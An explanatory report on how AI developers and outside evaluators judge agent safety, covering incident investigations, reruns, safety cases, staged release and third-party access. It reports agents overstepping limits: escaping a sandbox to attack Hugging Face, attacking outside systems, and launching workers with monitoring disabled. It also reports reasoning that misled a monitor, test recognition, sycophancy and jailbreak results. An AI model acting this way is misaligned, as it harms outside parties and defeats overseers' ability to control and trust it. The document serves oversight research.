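The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish the sequence of events, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether the agents tried to deceive anyone, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants investigators to look for causes in the models' training. Investigators can't answer all of these questions from transcripts, so they would also need to run the models and analyze the training data.

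The first explanation of why AI agents did something can be wrong. According to The Decoder, OpenAI initially reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

Anthropic also had to revise its first account. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they thought their targets were part of a simulation. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats a critic's complaint that the company also told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later backed away from that explanation.

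Anthropic changed its view after rerunning the models from points within the original transcripts. For example, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such signs after about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently interpret the results correctly, but the earlier part of the run had biased its judgement.

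Anthropic also used reruns to measure how quickly an instruction loses its effect. It inserted a reminder to interact only with systems named in the task, shortly before the point where Mythos 5 had taken a harmful action. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. A developer who tested the reminder only on the next reply would greatly overestimate how well it works in a long run.

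These experiments are better evidence than the model's own explanation, but they have limits. Anthropic often used another model to simulate what happened next and grade the results, and people couldn't check every grade. The reruns also started from transcripts that already contained much of the misconduct, which may have encouraged the model to continue.

### When tests stop a release

Testing sometimes reveals a problem before release. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

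OpenAI could act on this result without knowing how often its tests miss failures. Even if a checker finds only one failure in ten, people can confirm that the one it finds is real. But how much a clean result shows depends on how well the checker detects failures and which conditions the tests cover. Anthropic's audits missed the conditions that led to its incidents, so they could not show that its models would behave safely in those conditions.

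A single failure refutes a claim that a model never attacks outside systems, but not necessarily a claim that it does so in at most one session in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, 3,000 tests would still have a 26% chance of producing at least one failure. If the harm is severe enough, though, a developer might reasonably stop a release after one confirmed case without waiting to estimate the rate.

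A failure in a test also doesn't prove that the same thing would happen to customers. The test may be unrealistic, or safeguards switched off for it might have prevented the harm. OpenAI may therefore have held back a model that would have caused no harm. Because that version wasn't released, the record of deployed systems can't show whether holding it back was right.

### What incident records leave out

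An incident record lists failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. For the Anthropic incidents, the rate depends heavily on which runs one counts. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Seven harmful runs in 481 million is a rate of about one in 69 million.

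But most of those runs probably gave the model no chance to attack a real system. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. Six of the seven harmful runs were among them, a rate of about one in 23,500. The number of tests that were both impossible to solve and connected to the internet must be smaller than 141,000. In simulations of those conditions, Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 82% of runs.

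A record also includes only the incidents that somebody happened to find. Anthropic's monitoring had largely left out evaluations, so it began looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Its first search missed the earliest incident, which dated from January 2026. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

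The larger search filtered for transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that matched. It found all four known incidents again. This is reassuring, but a search that detects only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. Its designers also already knew what those incidents looked like. Mythos 5's reasoning had led one of Anthropic's monitors to classify its attack as harmless, so Claude may have dismissed similar cases in this search.

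Companies themselves supply most of the facts. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress repeated questions that Anthropic's first reply had not answered: whether anyone had noticed unusual network activity in the test environments before July 23, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. The Next Web reports that filters for biological weapons had been off during 133 million chats with contractors. Anthropic says it found no evidence of misuse, but this is reassuring only to the extent that its later search could detect misuse.

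Some records may be missing because of the misconduct itself. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring switched off, and according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's system also has simple ways to disable monitoring. If badly behaved agents are more likely to disable monitoring, the remaining transcripts will make the agents look safer than they are.

METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The incidents show that more than one company's agents behave this way, but without a count of comparable runs they can't show which company's agents are safest. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes four serious incidents may appear less safe than one that has never searched its transcripts.

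## What would justify a claim that a system is safe enough

Tests, audits and incident records all leave gaps, so a developer who wants to justify a release has to combine them in an argument. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Offshore regulations from 1992 require energy companies to write them. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one standard diagram notation.

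AI researchers took up the idea in earnest in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they pose no unacceptable risk. Anthropic wrote that year that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It thought a safety case should instead give a clear argument that others can check, ideally ending in an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

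### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into sub-claims, each with its own evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. Suppose a shop claims that its AI agent won't show one customer's address to another. One sub-claim might be that the agent can open only the records of the customer who has signed in. The evidence could be the permission settings and failed attempts to get around them.

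A defeater is a doubt that could undermine the argument. Here, one might be that the testers tried the shop's website but not its phone app. The shop could test the app, limit the claim to the website, or list the doubt as unresolved.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, for a worked AI safety case. In one, two claims about what the system is unable to do rest on the same kind of proxy evaluation, a test that stands in for the real task. Shared evidence like this can make a case look stronger than it is. Suppose the system is safe if either claim is true, and each claim has a 10% chance of being false. Both would be false only 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but could be false up to 10% of the time if both depended on one flawed test.

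An unresolved defeater doesn't necessarily invalidate the safety case. The paper points out that many of the defeaters it lists would invalidate an argument that relied only on the system's inability to do harm, but they matter less here because this case also relies on oversight and other safeguards.

### Four grounds for calling a system safe

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. The system may be unable to cause one, safeguards may prevent one, the developer may be able to trust the system, or trustworthy AI advisers may vouch for it.

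Of the arguments that a system is safe enough, the argument that it is unable to cause severe harm depends least on checking long interactions. Testers give the model a dangerous task and can often judge the outcome without reading how the model got there. But the model has to perform as well as it can, with as much time and as many tools as a determined user would give it. The argument also stops working as models improve. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as "High" capability when it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and requires safeguards before release. The case for releasing such a model therefore has to rest at least partly on something other than inability.

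When a developer relies on prevention, how much it has to check depends on the safeguard. An engineer can test a network barrier without reading any transcripts, but a monitor has to recognize misconduct in them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face attack that sandboxes alone can't contain highly capable models. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environments. Their failure would be good evidence only if they were really trying, so even this case for prevention depends partly on trusting models.

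Trust depends most on checking long interactions, because the developer has to know what the model would do when it has the ability and opportunity to cause harm. An assessment that Apollo Research is carrying out at OpenAI shows what the sub-claims might be. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion (covertly working against the developer's intentions), that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claims about tests and internal use depend on the one about detectability, because finding no subversion would be weak evidence if people couldn't detect the reasoning behind it.

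Most developers will combine these grounds. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and increasingly on alignment and system-level controls as the model gets broader access. So it relies more on trust as the model's work becomes more varied and harder to check.

### When models certify models

Clymer and colleagues call relying on AI advisers "deference". It is meant for systems so capable that people can no longer judge them directly. A limited form already exists. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring includes investigative agents that can read a full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

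The argument for deference is that people already rely on experts whose work they can't follow. A patient can trust a surgeon with a good record without understanding the operation. An AI adviser could earn trust in a similar way, by giving correct verdicts on many cases where people know the answer.

However, people could judge those cases without the adviser. An adviser that finds 95% of known faults in transcripts that take an hour to read may still do much worse on a run that would take a person months. It may also have the same blind spots as the system it is judging, or deliberately give a false verdict. Someone also has to certify the adviser. People might certify one model, which then certifies a stronger one, and so on for ten steps. If each verdict has an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time.

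Advisers can partly avoid this problem by giving people evidence they can check. If an adviser says that an agent broke its instructions and points to the passage, a person can read the passage without having to trust the adviser. But if the adviser says that 13 million tokens contain no violation, no single passage can confirm it. For now, AI advisers can support a decision to stop a release much better than a decision to go ahead. To use a favourable verdict, a developer would still need to know how often the adviser misses faults in long transcripts, which is the problem that deference was supposed to solve.

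### From clean tests to a safe release

Suppose a developer's main evidence is that a model passed its tests. To conclude that the model is safe enough to release, the developer needs five further premises:

1. The tests resemble real use, including its length.
2. The developer knows the checker's detection rate.
3. The checker doesn't share the system's blind spots.
4. The model behaves in tests as it does in use.
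5. The remaining risk is tolerable, and someone would notice failures and stop them in time.

According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, test results have to generalize both from the model alone to an agent with tools and other software around it, and from the tested situations to all the relevant real ones. A developer can never test every situation, because real users will always do things that no tester thought of. But it can restrict the product to situations similar to those it has tested, for example by ending each session when it reaches the length of the longest tests. This makes the product less useful, and the developer has to keep checking whether users have changed what they do with it.

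A detection rate measured on planted faults covers only the kinds of faults somebody thought to plant. The best response is to measure each kind separately, use the lowest rate, and add checks that don't depend on anyone recognizing a fault in a transcript. A company's accounts show how much money an agent has paid out, even if its messages look harmless, and network logs show whether it contacted an outside system. These records can catch unfamiliar misconduct, but only if it leaves a trace in them.

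People can share an agent's blind spots just as judge models can, especially if the same team decided what the agent should do and what the reviewers should look for. A developer who adds a second checker can test whether it catches faults the first one misses by giving both the same planted faults. If each catches 70 of 100 and their misses are independent, together they should catch about 91. If together they catch only 75, the second checker has added five. The developer should then look for a checker that works differently, though the test measures overlap only on the planted faults.

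The premise that a model behaves in tests as it does in use is harder to defend, because models can recognize tests. OpenAI proposes tracking how often models recognize tests and setting thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The developer can also make its claim more cautious by counting recognized tests as no evidence. The rule of three, corrected for the checker's detection rate s and the share r of tests that the model recognizes, gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(ns(1 − r)) after n clean tests. With 3,000 tests, a detection rate of 70% and half of the tests recognized, the bound is about 0.29%. But nobody yet has the trustworthy estimate of r that this calculation requires. Developers can avoid the problem by observing real use, though ordinary work rarely gives a model the chance to do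 something catastrophic.

The final premise can fail even if all the others hold, because an agent can do damage faster than people can respond. OpenAI has some evidence that it could now respond in time. Business Today reports that the company replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new safeguards in place. They alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, which would have left more than 30 hours to stop the agents before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI built these safeguards after the incident, and another attack might be faster or look different. The replay also tested only the alert, so it doesn't show how quickly people would have stopped the agents.

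### A case where the argument works

Here is an invented example in which all five premises are reasonable. An online shop wants an agent to answer questions about orders. The agent can change an order or give a customer up to $50 in store credit, and staff can reverse either. Each conversation ends after 20 turns, and the agent keeps no memory of earlier ones. The shop expects 100,000 conversations a week and plans to have staff read 200 of them, chosen at random. It claims that over the next three months, the agent will make a wrong change or give a wrong credit in no more than one conversation in 500.

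First the shop runs a trial with 3,000 randomly chosen customers. Staff read each transcript before the agent's changes take effect. At 1,000 words per transcript and 250 words a minute, this takes one person about five working weeks. The staff have already caught 80 of 100 planted faults, so their true detection rate for such faults is probably at least 70%. They find no faults in the trial. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/(3,000 × 0.7), or about one in 700, which supports the claim. (The confidence is slightly below 95%, because the detection rate is also an estimate.)

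The trial resembles real use because it involves real customers and the same turn limit, and the agent has no obvious way to tell it from normal service. Staff can check the agent's changes against the shop's accounts, so they don't have to rely on its explanations. Up to 143 conversations a week could still go wrong, but they would cost the shop at most about $7,000 in store credit, much of which staff could recover.

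Suppose customers later discover a trick that raises the failure rate to 2%. Staff who read 200 random conversations a week and catch 70% of the failures in them would have a 94% chance of noticing at least one in the first week.

The claim doesn't cover everything the agent might do. If the agent wrongly tells a customer with a nut allergy that a cake is safe to eat, the shop can't undo the harm by reversing a credit. The shop would need to make a separate case for that risk or stop the agent from answering such questions.

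### Lifting the limits

If the shop removes the turn limit, the premise that the tests resemble real use fails first. The trial did not test the agent's behaviour at turn 500, and Salmani and Lewis found that small models kept getting less safe well beyond the first few replies. The shop could run another trial with conversations of 1,000 turns, but each would contain about 50,000 words, and one person would need about five years to read 3,000 of them. The shop would probably use a judge model instead, and would then need to know the judge's detection rate on long conversations and whether it shares the agent's blind spots.

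Suppose the shop keeps the turn limit but lets the agent send money to outside bank accounts, from which staff can't recover it. The evidence still supports an upper bound of one in 700, but the remaining risk is no longer tolerable, because up to 143 wrong transfers a week could now be permanent. The shop would need about 22 million clean conversations to support a claim of at most one wrong transfer a year. For even riskier actions, such as changing live computer systems, it might have to test the agent in a simulation, which the agent could recognize as a test.

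If the shop stops the random review, it can no longer assume that someone will notice failures. The trial still supports the claim on the day of release, but its results go out of date as products and customers change. The shop can't rely on complaints to reveal failures, because customers who receive too much credit have little reason to complain. If it replaces the staff reviewers with a copy of the agent's own model, the copy will at least read the transcripts, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

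All five premises are in doubt when an agent works for days on live systems, takes irreversible actions and has only a related model to check it. More clean tests of the same kind wouldn't fix the argument, because the developer wouldn't know what a clean test showed.

### Releasing in stages

A developer could reply that it doesn't need to prove so much in advance, because it can release a system to a few people, watch what happens, fix the problems and then let more people use it. OpenAI wrote that its experience with the long-running model had reinforced the value of this approach, because limited internal use exposed failures its tests had missed. OpenAI now divides the process into research, use by its own employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

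Staged release has the advantage of providing evidence from actual use, but some failures will occur before anyone notices one. If reviewers read a random fraction q of conversations and catch a fraction s of the failures in them, an average of 1/(qs) failures will occur by the time they detect the first. For the shop, which reads 200 of 100,000 conversations and catches 70% of the failures in them, the average is about 700. If it starts with 2,000 conversations a week and still reads 200, the average falls to about 14. A small first stage is safer partly because the same reviewers can check a larger share of the conversations.

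But even if the staff read every conversation, the average is still 1.4, because they miss some failures and can detect a failure only after it has happened. If even one failure would be intolerable, monitoring after the fact can't replace safeguards that work in advance. OpenAI partly accepts this in its Preparedness Framework. One of its criteria for deciding which risks to prepare for in advance is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". At the "Critical" level, where a model could introduce unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before deployment.

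David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, objects more broadly that fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI agents act autonomously, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have backup systems to stop one human error from causing a disaster.

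Defenders of staged release could respond that early stages can reveal failed attempts as well as actual harm. If a model tries to leave a sandbox and fails, the developer gets a warning without anyone being hurt. This is a good reason to combine stages with strong containment. But this combination doesn't help if the model waits until it has more access, or if the containment fails, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

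### OpenAI's proposal for training

The Hugging Face attack also showed that a model can cause harm before anyone decides to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed that developers write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and says that AI's unpredictability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

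Some of the proposals would support the premises about testing and monitoring. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to store transcripts in a form nobody can alter, which would preserve evidence for later investigations, and to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders during training. If graders penalized bad reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out while still behaving badly, and monitors would lose one of their main sources of evidence.

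Other proposals concern decisions inside the company. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run. The managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically. Developers would also record where they had used a misaligned model to generate data or grade other models, so that they could remove the effects. This would help when one model has passed its mistakes on to another, but only if someone discovered that the first model was misaligned.

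Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks full adoption would be a huge improvement on current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of remaining risks, because a list can only include risks somebody has thought of. He also wants developers to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model strategically abandoned it. Otherwise, a developer could take a record with no successful attacks as evidence of good behaviour even though the model had tried many times.

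The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out the use of models inside and outside the company. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process and was reviewing models and safeguards at every stage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a further proposal, under which companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each set level of capability. At the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models become more capable. That is a sensible place to start, since a developer who can't monitor a model can't know the detection rate or expect to notice failures in time. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce these limits.

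### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues published their criticism in March 2026, before OpenAI's proposals. They argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but neglect much of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they take the system out of service. Most AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy, so developers argue that a system is safe because they found no problems in it. Feakins and colleagues say developers should also show that they made the system safe through careful decisions during its design and development. They compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test engines, for example against bird strikes, but the case for an engine's safety also depends on design choices that reduced the chance of failure.

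This criticism is especially strong for long interactions, because tests of the finished system cover so little of what it may do. Evidence from development can fill some of the gaps. For example, safety engineers keep a log of hazards throughout a project. Anthropic could have used one to record its decision to train Mythos 5 without the environments that teach a model to accept failure, and to make someone responsible for investigating the risk.

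Feakins and colleagues also warn about "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to approve a decision it has already made. They think this concern lies behind the objections of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who believes that safety cases worsen developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case requires developers to collect evidence about risks throughout development. That describes good practice, but a company under pressure to release a model could still write the safety case after deciding to release it.

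Established methods may not transfer fully either. Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods will be hard to apply to systems as unpredictable as frontier AI. Their sample case groups the controls for each danger by whether they apply during development, at deployment or afterwards, and draws its evidence from existing AI research. This gives developers a better way to organize their evidence, but it doesn't measure how many faults their checkers miss.

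Even a good safety case leaves some residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Multiplying probability by severity doesn't help if the possible harm is human extinction and counts as infinitely severe, because any probability above zero would then rule out release. British safety regulation instead requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer could meet this test and still be left with a risk that most people would reject. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers all need to help decide how much residual risk to tolerate. Under OpenAI's training guidelines, its own senior managers would approve or veto each run.

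## Whether developers can judge their own systems, and what outsiders add

Managers at an AI company who approve its safety case have a conflict of interest, because the company wants to sell the product they are judging. But the company usually knows more than anyone else about whether the product is safe.

### What developers know and what they stand to gain

A developer has the model's weights, its training data and records of staff using it, often for months before outsiders see the model. It also has the resources to run thousands of long tests. Access to training data can determine whether a problem is found. In the 2025 auditing game, every team that could search the training data found the model's hidden objective, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. A developer can also act on what it finds by retraining the model or delaying its release.

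But the developer also chooses the tests and decides which results to publish, so it can mislead people without reporting any false results. Suppose a model fails 4 of 20 possible tests. If someone picks ten of the tests at random, the model has about a 4% chance of passing all ten. A developer that picks ten after seeing the results can always report ten passes. Even a developer that picks them in advance and in good faith may favour tests for the risks it has already worked on.

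Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, thinks the public can't fully trust AI companies' accounts of their models' safety. He also said that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how the companies themselves have used the models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan has just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders, so he isn't hostile to the companies.

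### When the developer's model does the testing

Developers increasingly use their own models to run and grade evaluations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes an example. At Anthropic, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals invented situations and talked to the models under test. It produced about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. The ordinary Claude Opus 4 then scored them. Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models under test, so it graded some of its own conversations.

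Bowman and colleagues caution that automated scoring of such long, unusual conversations "is not completely reliable". They found the scores most reasonable for serious misuse. They also say the absolute scores mean little, because these depend on which behaviours the auditor happened to look for as it started from a fairly arbitrary set of 250 prompts.

The identity of the model being scored was usually hidden from the judge, and OpenAI's o3 often did as well as Anthropic's best models or better, so the judge's scores weren't simply biased towards Claude. But the judge could still have missed the same faults in every model, and comparing the models wouldn't reveal that.

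Anthropic has since asked a model to review its safety argument as well. According to The Next Web, the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether its draft August 2026 *Risk Report* misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes, too little time for a person to search that much material. The model began by pointing out that a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models, but the conflict of interest remains despite that disclosure.

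### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The conversations that Claude Opus 4 graded came from an exchange in June and July 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal tests on each other's public models with some external safeguards relaxed. Both companies published their results on the same day in August.

Anthropic found no model from either company to be severely misaligned. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks, and in most cases the simulated user only had to ask. Every model except o3 also had some trouble with sycophancy, flattering or agreeing with users too readily. The worst cases developed over several turns. When a simulated user seemed delusional, the model generally pushed back at first and suggested getting help, but became encouraging after the user ignored this advice.

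OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But on one jailbreak test, they matched o3 once OpenAI corrected for errors by its automated grader. Without this correction, OpenAI would have published an unfairly low score for a competitor's models.

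Some of OpenAI's multi-turn tests could have favored Claude. People had written the user messages while trying to break particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude unchanged. A real attacker would have adapted to Claude's replies and looked for its weaknesses. OpenAI wasn't surprised that the Claude models did well on these tests, and warned against treating the results as a strict comparison.

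The exchange added tests that each company might not have thought of. OpenAI valued Anthropic's scenarios about whistleblowing and other bizarre behaviour, and Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can explore every useful test. But both companies tested models that were already public, so the exchange came too late to inform the decisions to release them. Anthropic also left out any test that required access to a model's private reasoning. And a company might exaggerate a competitor's faults, or judge it leniently in the hope of getting the same treatment.

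### Whether companies act on outside findings

Outside tests make a product safer only if somebody responds to them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard, looked for public evidence of such responses. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

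Of these, 211 were adverse findings about a named model or developer that could matter for safety under the developers' own published frameworks, and 179 of those met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. The researchers checked whether the company had publicly described a specific and proportionate fix for each significant risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked the fix to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%).

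The true share of findings that led to a fix could be well above 14%, because a company that fixed a problem without publicly crediting the evaluator would count as not having responded. OpenAI's reaction to the 2025 exchange shows how easily this could happen. It said GPT-5 had improved on sycophancy and misuse, two weaknesses that Anthropic had found, but said it was already working on both.

But customers and regulators can't see private fixes either. If an evaluator reports a dangerous fault and the company doesn't say specifically how it responded, they don't know whether the next version still has it. The researchers found some effect on government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and just one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying fixes, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and transport.

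### Why access is not enough

In September 2026, after AI companies had promised to let outside evaluators see more of their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* asked how to make the resulting evaluations useful. An evaluator who can see everything still needs enough time to study it and the freedom to report what they find.

Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An evaluator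 with only four days might not have time to let a long-running agent finish.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". A company can give its next model to another evaluator, and an evaluator without access has much less to study. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with employees of those companies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations.

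Such ties would be hard to avoid altogether. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. The field has only a few dozen organizations. Academics and government agencies can also evaluate models, though they may depend on the same companies for access.

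Despite these ties, outsiders publish unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR had seen nonpublic material, so it could judge the argument better than most readers. Outsiders also find faults in safeguards. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

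### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most extensive outside assessment so far shows that access can add a great deal, though little of the evidence may reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Faster progress leaves everyone less time to establish whether a model is safe to release, though METR did not assess that question for any particular model.

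METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and thought AI use probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times alongside its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't yet released. Outsiders who knew only the public models could have missed much of the acceleration.

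In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

However, readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of what might slow progress. METR had found no major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident in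 this conclusion.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through the assessment. They conclude that voluntary arrangements probably won't be enough in the long run. Apollo evaluates AI companies itself, so it might benefit if outside assessment were required, but METR's own account of the redactions supports the criticism.

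Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He also said METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions.

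McCandlish has a point about the danger of publishing the details, but the company could show them in confidence to a second evaluator or a government agency, which could then say whether it agreed with METR. A second opinion would be especially useful because METR's researchers disagreed about some of the evidence, and both they and Anthropic's staff were unsure how to interpret it.

Some outside reviews have needed little redaction. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it found five redactions and thought the company had labelled nearly all of them appropriately. In its May report on agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The November assessment examined what was making Anthropic faster, which is much closer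 to a trade secret.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Its first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR found that neither company mentioned this possible conflict of interest in its press release. OpenAI has said it will let outsiders in too.

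The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, goes further. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content. McCandlish says the heavily redacted assessment was separate from this programme.

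Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August *Risk Report*, is at this level. If the company can block critical reviews, a published favorable review is weaker evidence.

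METR's team can test a safety claim as well as the process behind it. But Anthropic chose METR and entered the arrangement voluntarily. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them.

### What developers have to let others check

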